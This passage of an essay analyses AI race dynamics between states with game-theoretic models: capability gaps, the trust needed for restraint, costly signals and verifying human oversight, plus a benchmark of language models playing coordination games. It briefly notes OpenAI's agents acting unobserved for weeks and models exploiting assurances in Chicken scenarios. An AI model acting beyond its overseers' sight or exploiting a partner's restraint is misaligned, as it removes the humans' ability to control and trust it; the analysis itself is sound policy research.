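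In these calculations, only a state's own risk affects its choice, and Tan's "saviour premium" disappears, because winning no longer protects anyone from the rival's AI. But a government that estimates its own risk at 2 percent will still join the race, however reckless it thinks its rival is. The Hugging Face breach is a reason to distrust such estimates, since OpenAI ran the tests itself but learned of the break-in after Hugging Face did.

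## Leaders and followers: when only one side wants restraint

The calculations so far have mostly been for two equal states, but one of them is now ahead. Epoch AI finds that American companies built every model at the frontier of AI between 2023 and the end of 2025. A leader may be able to slow down and still arrive first, while a follower may see cutting corners as its only chance of catching up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel and six colleagues that has not been peer-reviewed, can be used to work out when one side will hold back alone.

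### A race between unequal states

The model has four variables:

- Δ, the capability gap, is how far the leader is ahead, counting computing power, research progress and GDP. At Δ = 0 the states are level.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled ASI, measured in safe wins. Both states pay it, and it can be larger than 1.
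- σ is uncertainty. The paper describes it as doubt about whether ASI is possible, but in the formulas somebody always wins, so it really sets how often the weaker state wins anyway.

Each state either pauses or races. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, so its safety level s is 0.85. A state that pauses is perfectly safe and can still win, even when both states pause, so a pause in the model is slow and careful development. The model therefore fits human oversight better than it fits the moratorium in the paper's title. From here on, pausing means keeping oversight and racing means dropping it.

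When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Dropping oversight alone moves the gap by 0.15 in a state's favour. Let r be the rival's chance of winning when both choose alike, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. The four thresholds in the paper's appendix then reduce to two. A state does best to keep oversight:

- if its rival also keeps it, once C reaches W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × r − 1
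- even if its rival drops it, once C reaches sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × r − 1

With W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the thresholds are 5.18r − 1 and 19.73r − 1. Equal states have r = 0.5, so the thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. Below 1.59 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, between 1.59 and 8.86 it is an assurance game, and above 8.86 each state keeps oversight whatever the other does.

If the leader has a gap of 0.2 over the follower, it wins 88 percent of the time when both choose alike. Because the follower's chance is only 0.12, the leader's thresholds fall to −0.38 and 1.35. The negative threshold means that the leader will keep oversight whenever the follower does, however mild the catastrophe. The leader's chance of 0.88 raises the follower's thresholds to 3.56 and 16.4. If C is below 1.35, both race, but the leader does so only because the follower will. Between 1.35 and 3.56,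 the leader keeps oversight and the follower drops it, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.56, both keep it.

| Gap (Δ) | Leader's chance when both choose alike | Both drop oversight | Assurance game | Only the leader keeps oversight | Both keep oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73 percent | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
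| 0.2 | 88 percent | C below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95 percent | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

The assurance game disappears once the leader's chance passes about 79 percent. A leader that far ahead keeps oversight for its own reasons, so the follower does not have to wonder what it will do.

The payoffs at a gap of 0.2 and C = 2 show how much the leader loses through restraint. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff.

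| | Follower keeps oversight | Follower drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps oversight | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader drops oversight | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The follower always does better by dropping oversight, which raises its chance of winning against a careful leader from 12 to 38 percent. Oversight is a handicap in the strict sense here, because the leader's restraint helps its rival, which doesn't hold back in return. The leader wins 88 percent of the time if it races too and 62 percent if it holds back. It still holds back, because its restraint cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to under 6.

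The two sides could bargain, because the follower gains 0.09 by dropping oversight alone while the leader loses 0.37. If the leader could promise the follower about 34 percent of the prize, the follower would prefer to keep oversight, and the leader would expect 0.58 instead of 0.51. That share is well below the 49 percent that Tan's model requires between equals, but the follower would have to believe that a state with ASI would keep its promise.

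Earlier sections scored victory at 1, defeat at −1 and catastrophe at −9. Catastrophe is 8 points worse than defeat and victory is 2 points better, so C is 8/2, or 4. With these scores, equal states are in an assurance game, and a gap of 0.2 is enough for both to keep oversight. A government that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction has a C of zero, and races unless it is very far ahead. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, their essay on the paper, Roussel and colleagues say that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

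The 15 percent figure has more influence than it should, because s sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. If s is 0.95, racing carries a 5 percent risk, the median answer in the 2023 survey, and adds only a third as much speed as it does at 15 percent. At a gap of 0.2, the follower then races if C is below 5.9, and at C = 4 only the leader keeps oversight. There is no obvious reason why a 5 percent risk should add exactly 0.05 of capability.

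### Rivalry and knowledge of each other's progress

The model builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams.

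When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it a chance of just under 20 percent of a success worth 1. Letting the leader win gives the follower a 40 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of about 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity is 1, the leader must cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

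Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2, which means capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
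| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |

Two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's take full precautions, because each expects capability to matter more than a little corner-cutting. A team that knows it is weak has reason to cut corners, and so does one that knows a rival is just behind it. More enmity between teams raises the risk. More teams also raise it, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Extra teams then lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to win.

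This finding does not show that secrecy is safer, as some people have concluded, because the teams in the model choose once and have no agreement to keep. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. Secrecy may therefore make a race less intense when nobody is trying to stop it, but still undermine an attempt to stop one.

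Armstrong and colleagues also value disaster at 0, the same as a rival's success at an enmity of 1, so no outcome in their model is worse than complete defeat. In the newer model's terms, their C is zero. That is why their leader is reckless at a gap of 0.2, while the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model can be careful. The newer paper's main addition is a C that can differ from zero.

### How far China is behind

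Estimates of the gap depend heavily on how it is measured, and the most useful are in months. Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. For example, Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

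Comparisons of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones give smaller figures. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, but the four-month gap isn't necessarily China's, because a Chinese company could have a better model whose weights it hasn't released.

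In hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. But when the institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a later model, it was well behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, The Decoder reports.

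Percentage gaps are much less reliable. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 percent on a test called LiveBench, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3 percent figure is based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The following month, the leading models scored 65 and 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, a gap of 28 percent. Most of that increase comes from the change of test, because the best models bunch together near the top of an easier one.

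Those last scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which suggests that the gap could grow to nine months for two reasons. The US government has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries, and American companies have made it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs, a practice known as distillation. Several Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. The difference in hardware is far larger than the difference in models. The Decoder reports that an analysis cited by Anthropic forecasts that Huawei will supply about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, though Anthropic was using the figures to argue for defending the American lead in computing power.

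American officials use similar numbers. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Most serious estimates fall between four and nine months.

The example of two three-year projects, each with a standard deviation of 12 months in its finishing date, gives a rough way to convert a lead in months into the model's terms. A lead of four months makes the leader 59 percent likely to finish first, seven months 66 percent, and nine months 70 percent. All three are below the 79 percent at which a leader starts to hold back alone, so on these numbers the United States and China are close enough to be in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Changing that would take a lead of about 14 months. But if ASI were close, and each finishing date had a standard deviation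 of only four months, a seven-month lead would give the leader an 89 percent chance. The same lead improves the leader's odds much more near the end of a race than in the middle. The dispute over whether the lead is four months or nine therefore matters less than how soon and how predictably the race will end, about which there is far less evidence.

### Spending a lead on safety

The best-known argument for widening the American lead is that it would allow more caution. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects that did not slow down would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

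Whether the present lead is long enough depends on how much oversight slows research. In the three-year example, keeping human review causes a delay of about five and a half months if experiments are the bottleneck, which a seven-month lead would just cover. If dropping review doubled the speed of research, keeping it would cause an 18-month delay, far longer than any estimate of the lead. A leader that uses its seven months on careful testing this year also won't have them next year, when the systems will be more capable and presumably need more testing.

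However, slowing the leader may also slow the follower. If Chinese laboratories learn a good deal from American models, by distillation or by copying ideas that have been shown to work, an American slowdown would delay them too, and the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the slowdown. Amodei's warning applies most strongly if China no longer needs to learn from American models, which is somewhat at odds with the claim that distillation explains much of its progress.

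In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead would be enough for Washington. Qian asked people there how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down, and got no clear answer. Someone who accepts that China is months behind on frontier models can still point to a Chinese advantage elsewhere, such as its engineers, data or electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn more power into computing. Qian thinks few of these advantages would matter during a slowdown. If that is right, the obstacle is fear of defeat, which a longer lead would do little to reduce.

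There is a different reason for doubt in the model, where a lead also changes the follower's behaviour. The follower's threshold for keeping oversight is 1.6 when the states are equal and 3.6 at a gap of 0.2, and it climbs towards 4.2 as the gap grows. The threshold rises because a state that will almost certainly lose if it is careful has little reason to stay careful. But its carelessness does less harm as its chance of winning shrinks. At C = 2 and a gap of 0.3, the follower races but wins only 18 percent of the time, so the risk of catastrophe is under 3 percent.

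In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants to test how people behave in such a race. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately but raised the chance of a setback if they won. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no difference, although the researchers had predicted it would make people more careful. Players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead, and they tended to copy an opponent who had just chosen it.

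I would not put much weight on the result about position, because the researchers found it only after their planned tests failed, and it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead did not make them more careful. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment did not test a danger that both sides share. The finding that players copied their opponents was more robust, and it suggests that a leader's restraint might influence the follower even where the formulas predict it would not.

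How a leader gains its lead also matters. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. To use invented numbers, if export controls widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.40 to 0.375. Anyone who recommends hostile measures to gain time for safety therefore needs to show that the extra time would improve safety more than the added hostility would reduce it.

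### Different beliefs, more players and a race that continues

Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications in their model, one of which is that both states use the same C, the cost of catastrophe. If one of two equal states puts C at 1 and the other puts it at 12, the first will race and the second will keep oversight, whatever the other does. Oversight can therefore be a one-sided handicap even without a capability gap. Disagreement can also bring back the assurance game between unequal states. At a gap of 0.2, a leader with a C of 1 and a follower with a C of 5 would each keep oversight only if the other did.

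The model also has only two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this by pointing out that very few countries have the computing infrastructure and talent to build ASI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Probably few of these programmes could train a frontier model today. Extra followers make restraint harder for a leader. If it faces three racing followers instead of one, each 0.2 behind, and its odds against each are unchanged, its chance of winning with oversight falls from 62 to 35 percent. It will then hold back alone only if C is above 4.7, compared with 1.35 when there is one follower.

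Correcting the last omission favours restraint. The race stops when somebody wins, so, as in the moratorium model, only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that the loser carries on, and that any project that drops oversight has a separate 15 percent chance of causing catastrophe, whether it wins or loses. At a gap of 0.2, the leader then keeps oversight once C passes 0.84 instead of 1.35, and the follower does so once C passes 1.34 instead of 3.56, which narrows the range in which only the leader keeps oversight. These figures assume that the winner could not contain the loser's escaped system.

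## Why two willing states may still race

Two states can both prefer joint restraint and still race, because an assurance game has a second equilibrium in which each drops oversight only because it expects the other to. Some AI developers describe themselves as being in this position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and ask why coordination is so hard.

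### How much confidence restraint requires

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. If the state holds back too, it gets R with probability q and S otherwise. If it races, it gets T with probability q and P otherwise. Holding back is the better bet when

q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S)

R − T is what a state gives up by racing against a restrained rival, and P − S is what it gives up by holding back against one that races. Solving for q gives the required confidence, the lowest probability a state must give to its rival's restraint before its own restraint pays:

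required confidence = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

In the moratorium model, let W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, with a 12 percent risk of catastrophe. Mutual restraint is worth 0 and building alone is worth −0.20, so R − T is 0.20. If the rival builds, holding back is worth −1.96 and building is worth −1.08, so P − S is 0.88. A state should therefore hold back only if it is at least 0.88/1.08, or about 81 percent, confident that its rival will too. A state that is 75 percent confident should build, even though it would prefer that neither did.

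| Risk of catastrophe | Confidence needed if defeat is worth −1 | Confidence needed if defeat is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 12 percent | 81 percent | 93 percent |
| 20 percent | 44 percent | 71 percent |
| 30 percent | 26 percent | 51 percent |

Fear of defeat doesn't change the 10 percent threshold, but it raises the trust a state needs in its rival. If the rival builds, a state that holds back is certain to lose the race, while one that also builds has a 50 percent chance of losing. The worse defeat would be, the more a state is harmed by wrongly trusting its rival. Hunter Ash's worry about a rival building in secret therefore has some merit, since a country terrified of losing will need much better assurances than one that isn't.

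A state that has no idea what its rival will do might treat the two possibilities as equally likely. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the equilibrium that does better on that assumption risk-dominant. In these models, restraint is risk-dominant when the required confidence is below 50 percent, which happens above a risk of about 18 percent if defeat is worth −1 and above about 31 percent if it is worth −5. Between 10 and 18 percent, both states would be better off if neither built, but building is the safer choice for each.

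Katzke and Futerman argue that the critical level of confidence falls as the gap between the good equilibrium and the bad one widens. This holds when the gap widens because exploiting a restrained rival has become less attractive. With their illustrative payoffs, once the misprint is corrected, the critical level is only 11 percent. But the gap can also widen because defeat has become more frightening. At a 20 percent risk, lowering L, the payoff from defeat, from −1 to −5 widens the gap from 1.8 to 3.4 but raises the critical level from 44 to 71 percent. Fear of an arms race is therefore not enough by itself to make restraint easy.

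Under human oversight, both states go on building, and the required confidence is lower at any given risk if oversight works well. In the combined model, with x = 0.3 and perfectly safe supervised AI, a state needs 84 percent confidence at a 5 percent risk, 40 percent at a 10 percent risk, and 20 percent at 18.3 percent, the mean answer in the latest survey of AI researchers. If oversight only halves a 10 percent risk, the required confidence rises from 40 to 80 percent. Research that makes oversight more effective therefore reduces how much trust the states need.

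In the RAND model, the required confidence is (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, which is the speed advantage times the first-mover advantage, divided by the harm from the extra danger. With A = 10, B = 4, x = 0.3 and c = 2, it is 60 percent. If the winner promised to share enough of the benefits to raise B, the value of second place, to 8, the required confidence would fall to 20 percent. Abraham and colleagues do not calculate the required confidence, but it follows from their payoffs.

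The two sides may need different levels of confidence in each other. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with catastrophe costing four times what a safe win is worth (C = 4), two equal states each need about 31 percent. If one is ahead by a gap of 0.1, the leader needs only about 3 percent, because it will probably win even if it is careful, but the follower needs about 49 percent. On these numbers, if the United States is ahead, Beijing's trust in Washington matters more than Washington's trust in Beijing, which American debate dwells on.

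### What each side thinks the other believes

So far q has been a single number, but a government has to estimate it. To do so, it must judge whether its rival fears loss of control and whether the rival thinks the government fears it too.

Suppose Washington and Beijing both privately put the risk at 20 percent, and at that level each will hold back only if it is at least 44 percent sure that the other will. A government that put the risk at 5 percent would build regardless. Washington thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Beijing shares its alarm. But if Washington also believes that Beijing sees only a 30 percent chance that Washington is alarmed, it should expect Beijing to build even if Beijing is alarmed. Washington therefore builds too, and the two governments race despite having the same fear.

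Small differences in private estimates can be enough to cause a race. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied games in which each player sees the payoffs with a small error, and their argument applies here. Suppose two governments study similar evidence and reach risk estimates that usually differ by about a percentage point, but neither sees the other's estimate. A government that estimates 10.5 percent will hold back only if it is 95 percent confident that its rival will too. The rival's estimate may well be below 10 percent, in which case the rival builds regardless, so the government can't be that confident and builds as well. A government that estimates 11 percent needs 90 percent confidence, but it has to allow for a rival at 10.5 percent building too. The same reasoning applies to higher estimates up to about 18 percent, where 50 percent confidence is enough. Nobody expects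 cabinets to reason through dozens of such steps, but the argument explains how two governments that are both a little worried can end up in a race that neither wants.

If both governments see the same estimate, and each knows that the other has seen it, the chain never starts. Abraham and colleagues call for this kind of common knowledge, and they cite work, including a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, showing that changing what rivals know about each other can promote cooperation. A joint assessment by American and Chinese scientists would therefore be useful even if it told neither government anything new. A leader's speech is a weaker substitute. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions that Xi Jinping has referred to the risk of losing control of AI, but says an outsider can hardly tell what to make of it.

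### Signals that a racer would not send

A speech proves little because a government that planned to race would willingly give the same one. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of trust around this problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He defines trusting a state as believing that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. States can earn that trust with costly signals, which a trustworthy state would send but an untrustworthy one would lose too much by sending. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, whether or not the West made cuts too. A leader planning an attack would have wanted to keep those divisions.

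The earlier payoffs show how much a government must give up for a signal of restraint to be credible. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent and intends to build gets 0.50 instead of −0.45 if a gesture persuades its rival to hold back, so deceiving the rival is worth 0.95. A government that puts the risk at 20 percent sincerely wants restraint and gets 0 instead of −1.80 if the gesture works, so it gains 1.80. Any gesture that requires giving up more than 0.95 but less than 1.80 therefore separates the two, because only the sincere government gains by making it.

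If defeat is worth −5, deceiving the rival is worth 2.85 to the first government and the gesture is worth up to 3.40 to the second. A convincing signal now requires about three times as large a sacrifice, which leaves much less room below the most the second government would accept. Fear of defeat thus raises both the confidence a state needs and the sacrifice required to provide it.

Signals that fall short of this can still help. Suppose a state is 40 percent sure that its rival is sincere. If every sincere rival would make a gesture and one in four insincere rivals would make it as a bluff, seeing the gesture raises the state's confidence to 73 percent. That is just above the 71 percent needed when the risk is 20 percent and defeat is worth −5. If every insincere rival would bluff, the state's confidence stays at 40 percent.

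Such a gesture is hard to find for human oversight. It has to hurt a government that plans to race more than one that doesn't, and ideally it should leave the sender safe if the rival fails to respond. Gorbachev, for example, still had thousands of nuclear weapons after he withdrew his tanks. Letting foreign scientists watch how a laboratory approves changes to its models would hurt a racer, which has something to hide. But it would also reveal some of an honest laboratory's secrets, which a rival could use to catch up.

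### How people and machines choose

Coordination experiments support the worry that people drift towards the safe choice, though the result depends heavily on group size. In a 1990 study, the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people each choose a number from 1 to 7 at the same time. Everybody earned $1.30 if they all chose 7 and 70 cents if they all chose 1. Anyone who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. Within a few rounds, the lowest number in every group was 1, and it stayed there. When fixed pairs played the game repeatedly, most settled on 7.

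The difference comes from how confident each player must be in the others. Choosing 7 rather than 1 either gains or loses 60 cents, so it is worthwhile if a player sees at least a 50 percent chance that nobody will choose 1. With one partner, that means 50 percent confidence in the partner. With 14 others who choose independently, it means about 95 percent confidence in each. By the same reasoning, an agreement between two states should be easier to keep than one that needs dozens of companies. With the same payoffs, a state that needs 44 percent confidence in a single rival would need about 82 percent in each of four rivals if any one of them could start the race.

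Communication also helps. Russell Cooper and colleagues found in 1992 that pairs in a stag hunt nearly always settled on the safe choice when they couldn't talk, but mostly reached the better result when both could send a message first, even though the messages weren't binding. That is encouraging, but laboratory subjects risk only a few dollars and have no history of spying on each other.

Players in a set of exercises called Intelligence Rising behaved much more like rivals. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, with nearly 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Participants played the US and Chinese governments and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. An independent interviewer then questioned the three lead facilitators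 about what they had seen.

In the games, a race generally emerged. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. They tended to line up behind their own countries, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. Cooperation usually came only when a government imposed it by nationalising companies or partnering with them. Even when players had agreed to slow down, they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common. Yet the games that ended well nearly always involved coordination between players who had strong incentives to compete.

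This is weaker evidence than the number of games suggests. The facilitators did not compare different versions of the game, and the findings are their recollections of play, not counts of how often each thing happened. People who join an exercise about an AI race also expect one. The evidence is most useful for showing which obstacles willing players run into.

The facilitators' own views changed in a way that closely fits the formulas. Over the years, they became more accepting of the idea that China might "win" the race, particularly if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, and they came to see such guarantees as often necessary for a good outcome. A guarantee like this makes losing less bad. If it moved L from −5 to −1 at a 20 percent risk, a state that was only 50 percent sure of its rival would switch from building to holding back. But states might not believe the guarantee,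 since the winner could ignore it.

Suspicion can also reinforce itself. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 80 percent higher when the opponent had just chosen it. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it, so the first move may matter more than later ones.

Governments may also take advice from AI models, as the planners at Nellis did, so how the models play these games matters too. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios, including military escalation and election manipulation. Each scenario was written to match one of six simple games, and 317 were stag hunts. The models read each scenario as a story without numerical payoffs, and in the main test each model played both sides. The table gives the share of cases in which they reached the jointly best result.

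| Model | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85 percent | 18 percent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 percent | 84 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 percent | 98 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 percent | 59 percent |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26 percent | 8 percent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20 percent | 2 percent |
| Average of all 15 | 57 percent | 47 percent |

The models' cooperation rate was only ten points higher in the stag hunt, where cooperating can be in a player's own interest, than in the prisoner's dilemma, where it never is. Some models cooperated less in the stag hunt. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated almost always in the prisoner's dilemma but chose the safe option in 30 percent of stag hunts, the opposite of the pattern the payoffs favour. It may treat the prisoner's dilemma as a moral test and the safe option in a stag hunt as prudent.

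In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the two games where Cobben and colleagues measured the effect, adding the numerical payoffs made most models more selfish and the jointly best outcome about 11 percentage points less common. A ministry that gave its model a payoff table like the ones above might therefore get more aggressive advice than one that described the situation in words. Pairing different models with each other also lowered the scores by 6 points on average.

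Cobben and colleagues then found that a trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points across all six games. Messages and binding contracts backfired in Chicken. When told that the other side would give way, the models often pressed on, and the share of mutual crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts. An assurance helps only if the side that receives it would rather match restraint than exploit it. All these models are at least a generation old by late 2026, and GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems would advise a real government.

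### Checking on the rival

Verification, the methods by which one state can check that another is keeping a commitment, can give confidence that signals and conversation do not. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, much depends on how quickly the check works. Two firms, which could also stand for two states, keep improving their technology until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. While either is still advancing, a disaster may end the profits of both. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built, but earns less as its rival pulls ahead.

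If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both will eventually stop, because each knows that the other will follow its lead once the danger is growing faster than the profit from going further. But even with this perfect transparency, rivalry makes them stop later than they otherwise would. In one modelled example, the profit from better technology grows at a rate of 0.3 per period, and the danger starts at 0.2 per period and rises. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, they stop after about one period, with a 22 percent chance that disaster has already struck. If rivalry is moderate, with most of the market going to whoever is ahead, they stop after about three and a half periods, with a 78 percent chance of disaster.

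Now suppose each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. In the meantime, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger from the other's work continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. With a shorter delay, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

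Fudenberg and Koh also model firms that are unsure whether their rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high, two reasonable firms will very probably stop. At moderate trust, a small increase in detection speed can do harm, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop. Only a larger increase helps. Modest improvements in monitoring could therefore disappoint the governments that pay for them.

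In the model a stop is permanent, so a firm that detects one knows it will last. A state, however, can restore a human approval step one day and remove it the next. A data centre, by comparison, takes many months to build, which gives the other side time to react.

Katzke and Futerman think that a ban on superintelligence would be comparatively easy to verify because, under present methods, such a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could supplement the satellites, so a cheater would have to get past several checks. They also point out that the checks need not be perfect, because a state needs only enough confidence to pass its threshold. They acknowledge that verification could become harder if developers learned to spread training over many small sites or needed far less computing power.

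How good monitoring must be depends on how much a state trusts its rival to begin with. If a state is 50 percent sure that its rival is holding back, then in 100 such cases the rival would be holding back in 50 and secretly building in 50. Monitoring that catches 60 percent of secret builders and never raises a false alarm would catch 30 of them and find nothing in the other 70 cases. The rival is holding back in 50 of those 70, so when monitoring finds nothing, the state's confidence rises to 71 percent. The table shows how likely monitoring must be to catch a cheat for a state to reach each level of confidence.

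| Confidence before monitoring | Needed to reach 44 percent | Needed to reach 71 percent | Needed to reach 81 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | none | 58 percent | 77 percent |
| 20 percent | 69 percent | 90 percent | 94 percent |

Satellites might well have a 90 percent chance of detecting a giant data centre. The chance of detecting that a rival has removed a human approval step may be close to zero. Even if it were 10 percent, a state that began 50 percent confident that its rival was complying would be only 53 percent confident after finding no violation.

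Drawing on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, Katzke and Futerman explain that arms control works best when inspectors can tell the forbidden use of a technology from the permitted one, and when the technology is not closely integrated with the rest of a country's armed forces and economy. A superintelligence project meets both conditions fairly well, but an approval step meets them badly. The supervised and unsupervised versions of a targeting system may be the same software with one setting changed, and that software runs inside the command network that a military most wants to hide. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail.

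An inspector could ask for records of who approved each strike and how long they took. These would show whether approval was a real decision or a reflex, but also how the force plans and fights. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this conflict between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is so rare. A government determined to cheat could also forge the records, and even an honest one may not know whether its approvals are real decisions. OpenAI, for example, was unaware for weeks of what its own agents were doing.

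A rational state will still race if its confidence that its rival will keep the agreement is below the required level, and proof that the rival is rational doesn't show which of the two equilibria the rival expects. Katzke and Futerman are therefore too optimistic when they suggest that states might hardly need verification if each could show that it was reliably rational, on the grounds that a rational state would have no reason to break the agreement.

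Arms negotiators have faced this kind of detection problem before. In the 1970s, neither superpower could see how many warheads the other had put inside a missile. The SALT II treaty of 1979 therefore counted any missile of a type that had been tested with multiple warheads as carrying them. A similar rule for AI would count any system able to act without human approval as doing so. States would no longer need to detect how each system was actually used, but the rule would cover most advanced military software, and a state that really kept people in charge would get no credit for it.

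A more promising approach is to check something visible that reduces the gain from hidden cheating. In the earlier example of two three-year research projects, dropping human review gave one project an 86 percent chance of finishing first if review was the bottleneck, but only 63 percent if experiments on scarce chips were. At a 10 percent risk, and assuming supervised AI is safe, the confidence each side needs in the other's review is 72 percent in the first case and 26 percent in the second. A limit on computing power, which satellites and chip records could help to check, would keep experiments scarce and so reduce the trust each side needs in reviewers it cannot see. The limit wouldn't help in the case of the commander with ten minutes to approve a plan, because the time she could save doesn't depend on how many chips her country has.

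## Repeated choices, retaliation and sabotage

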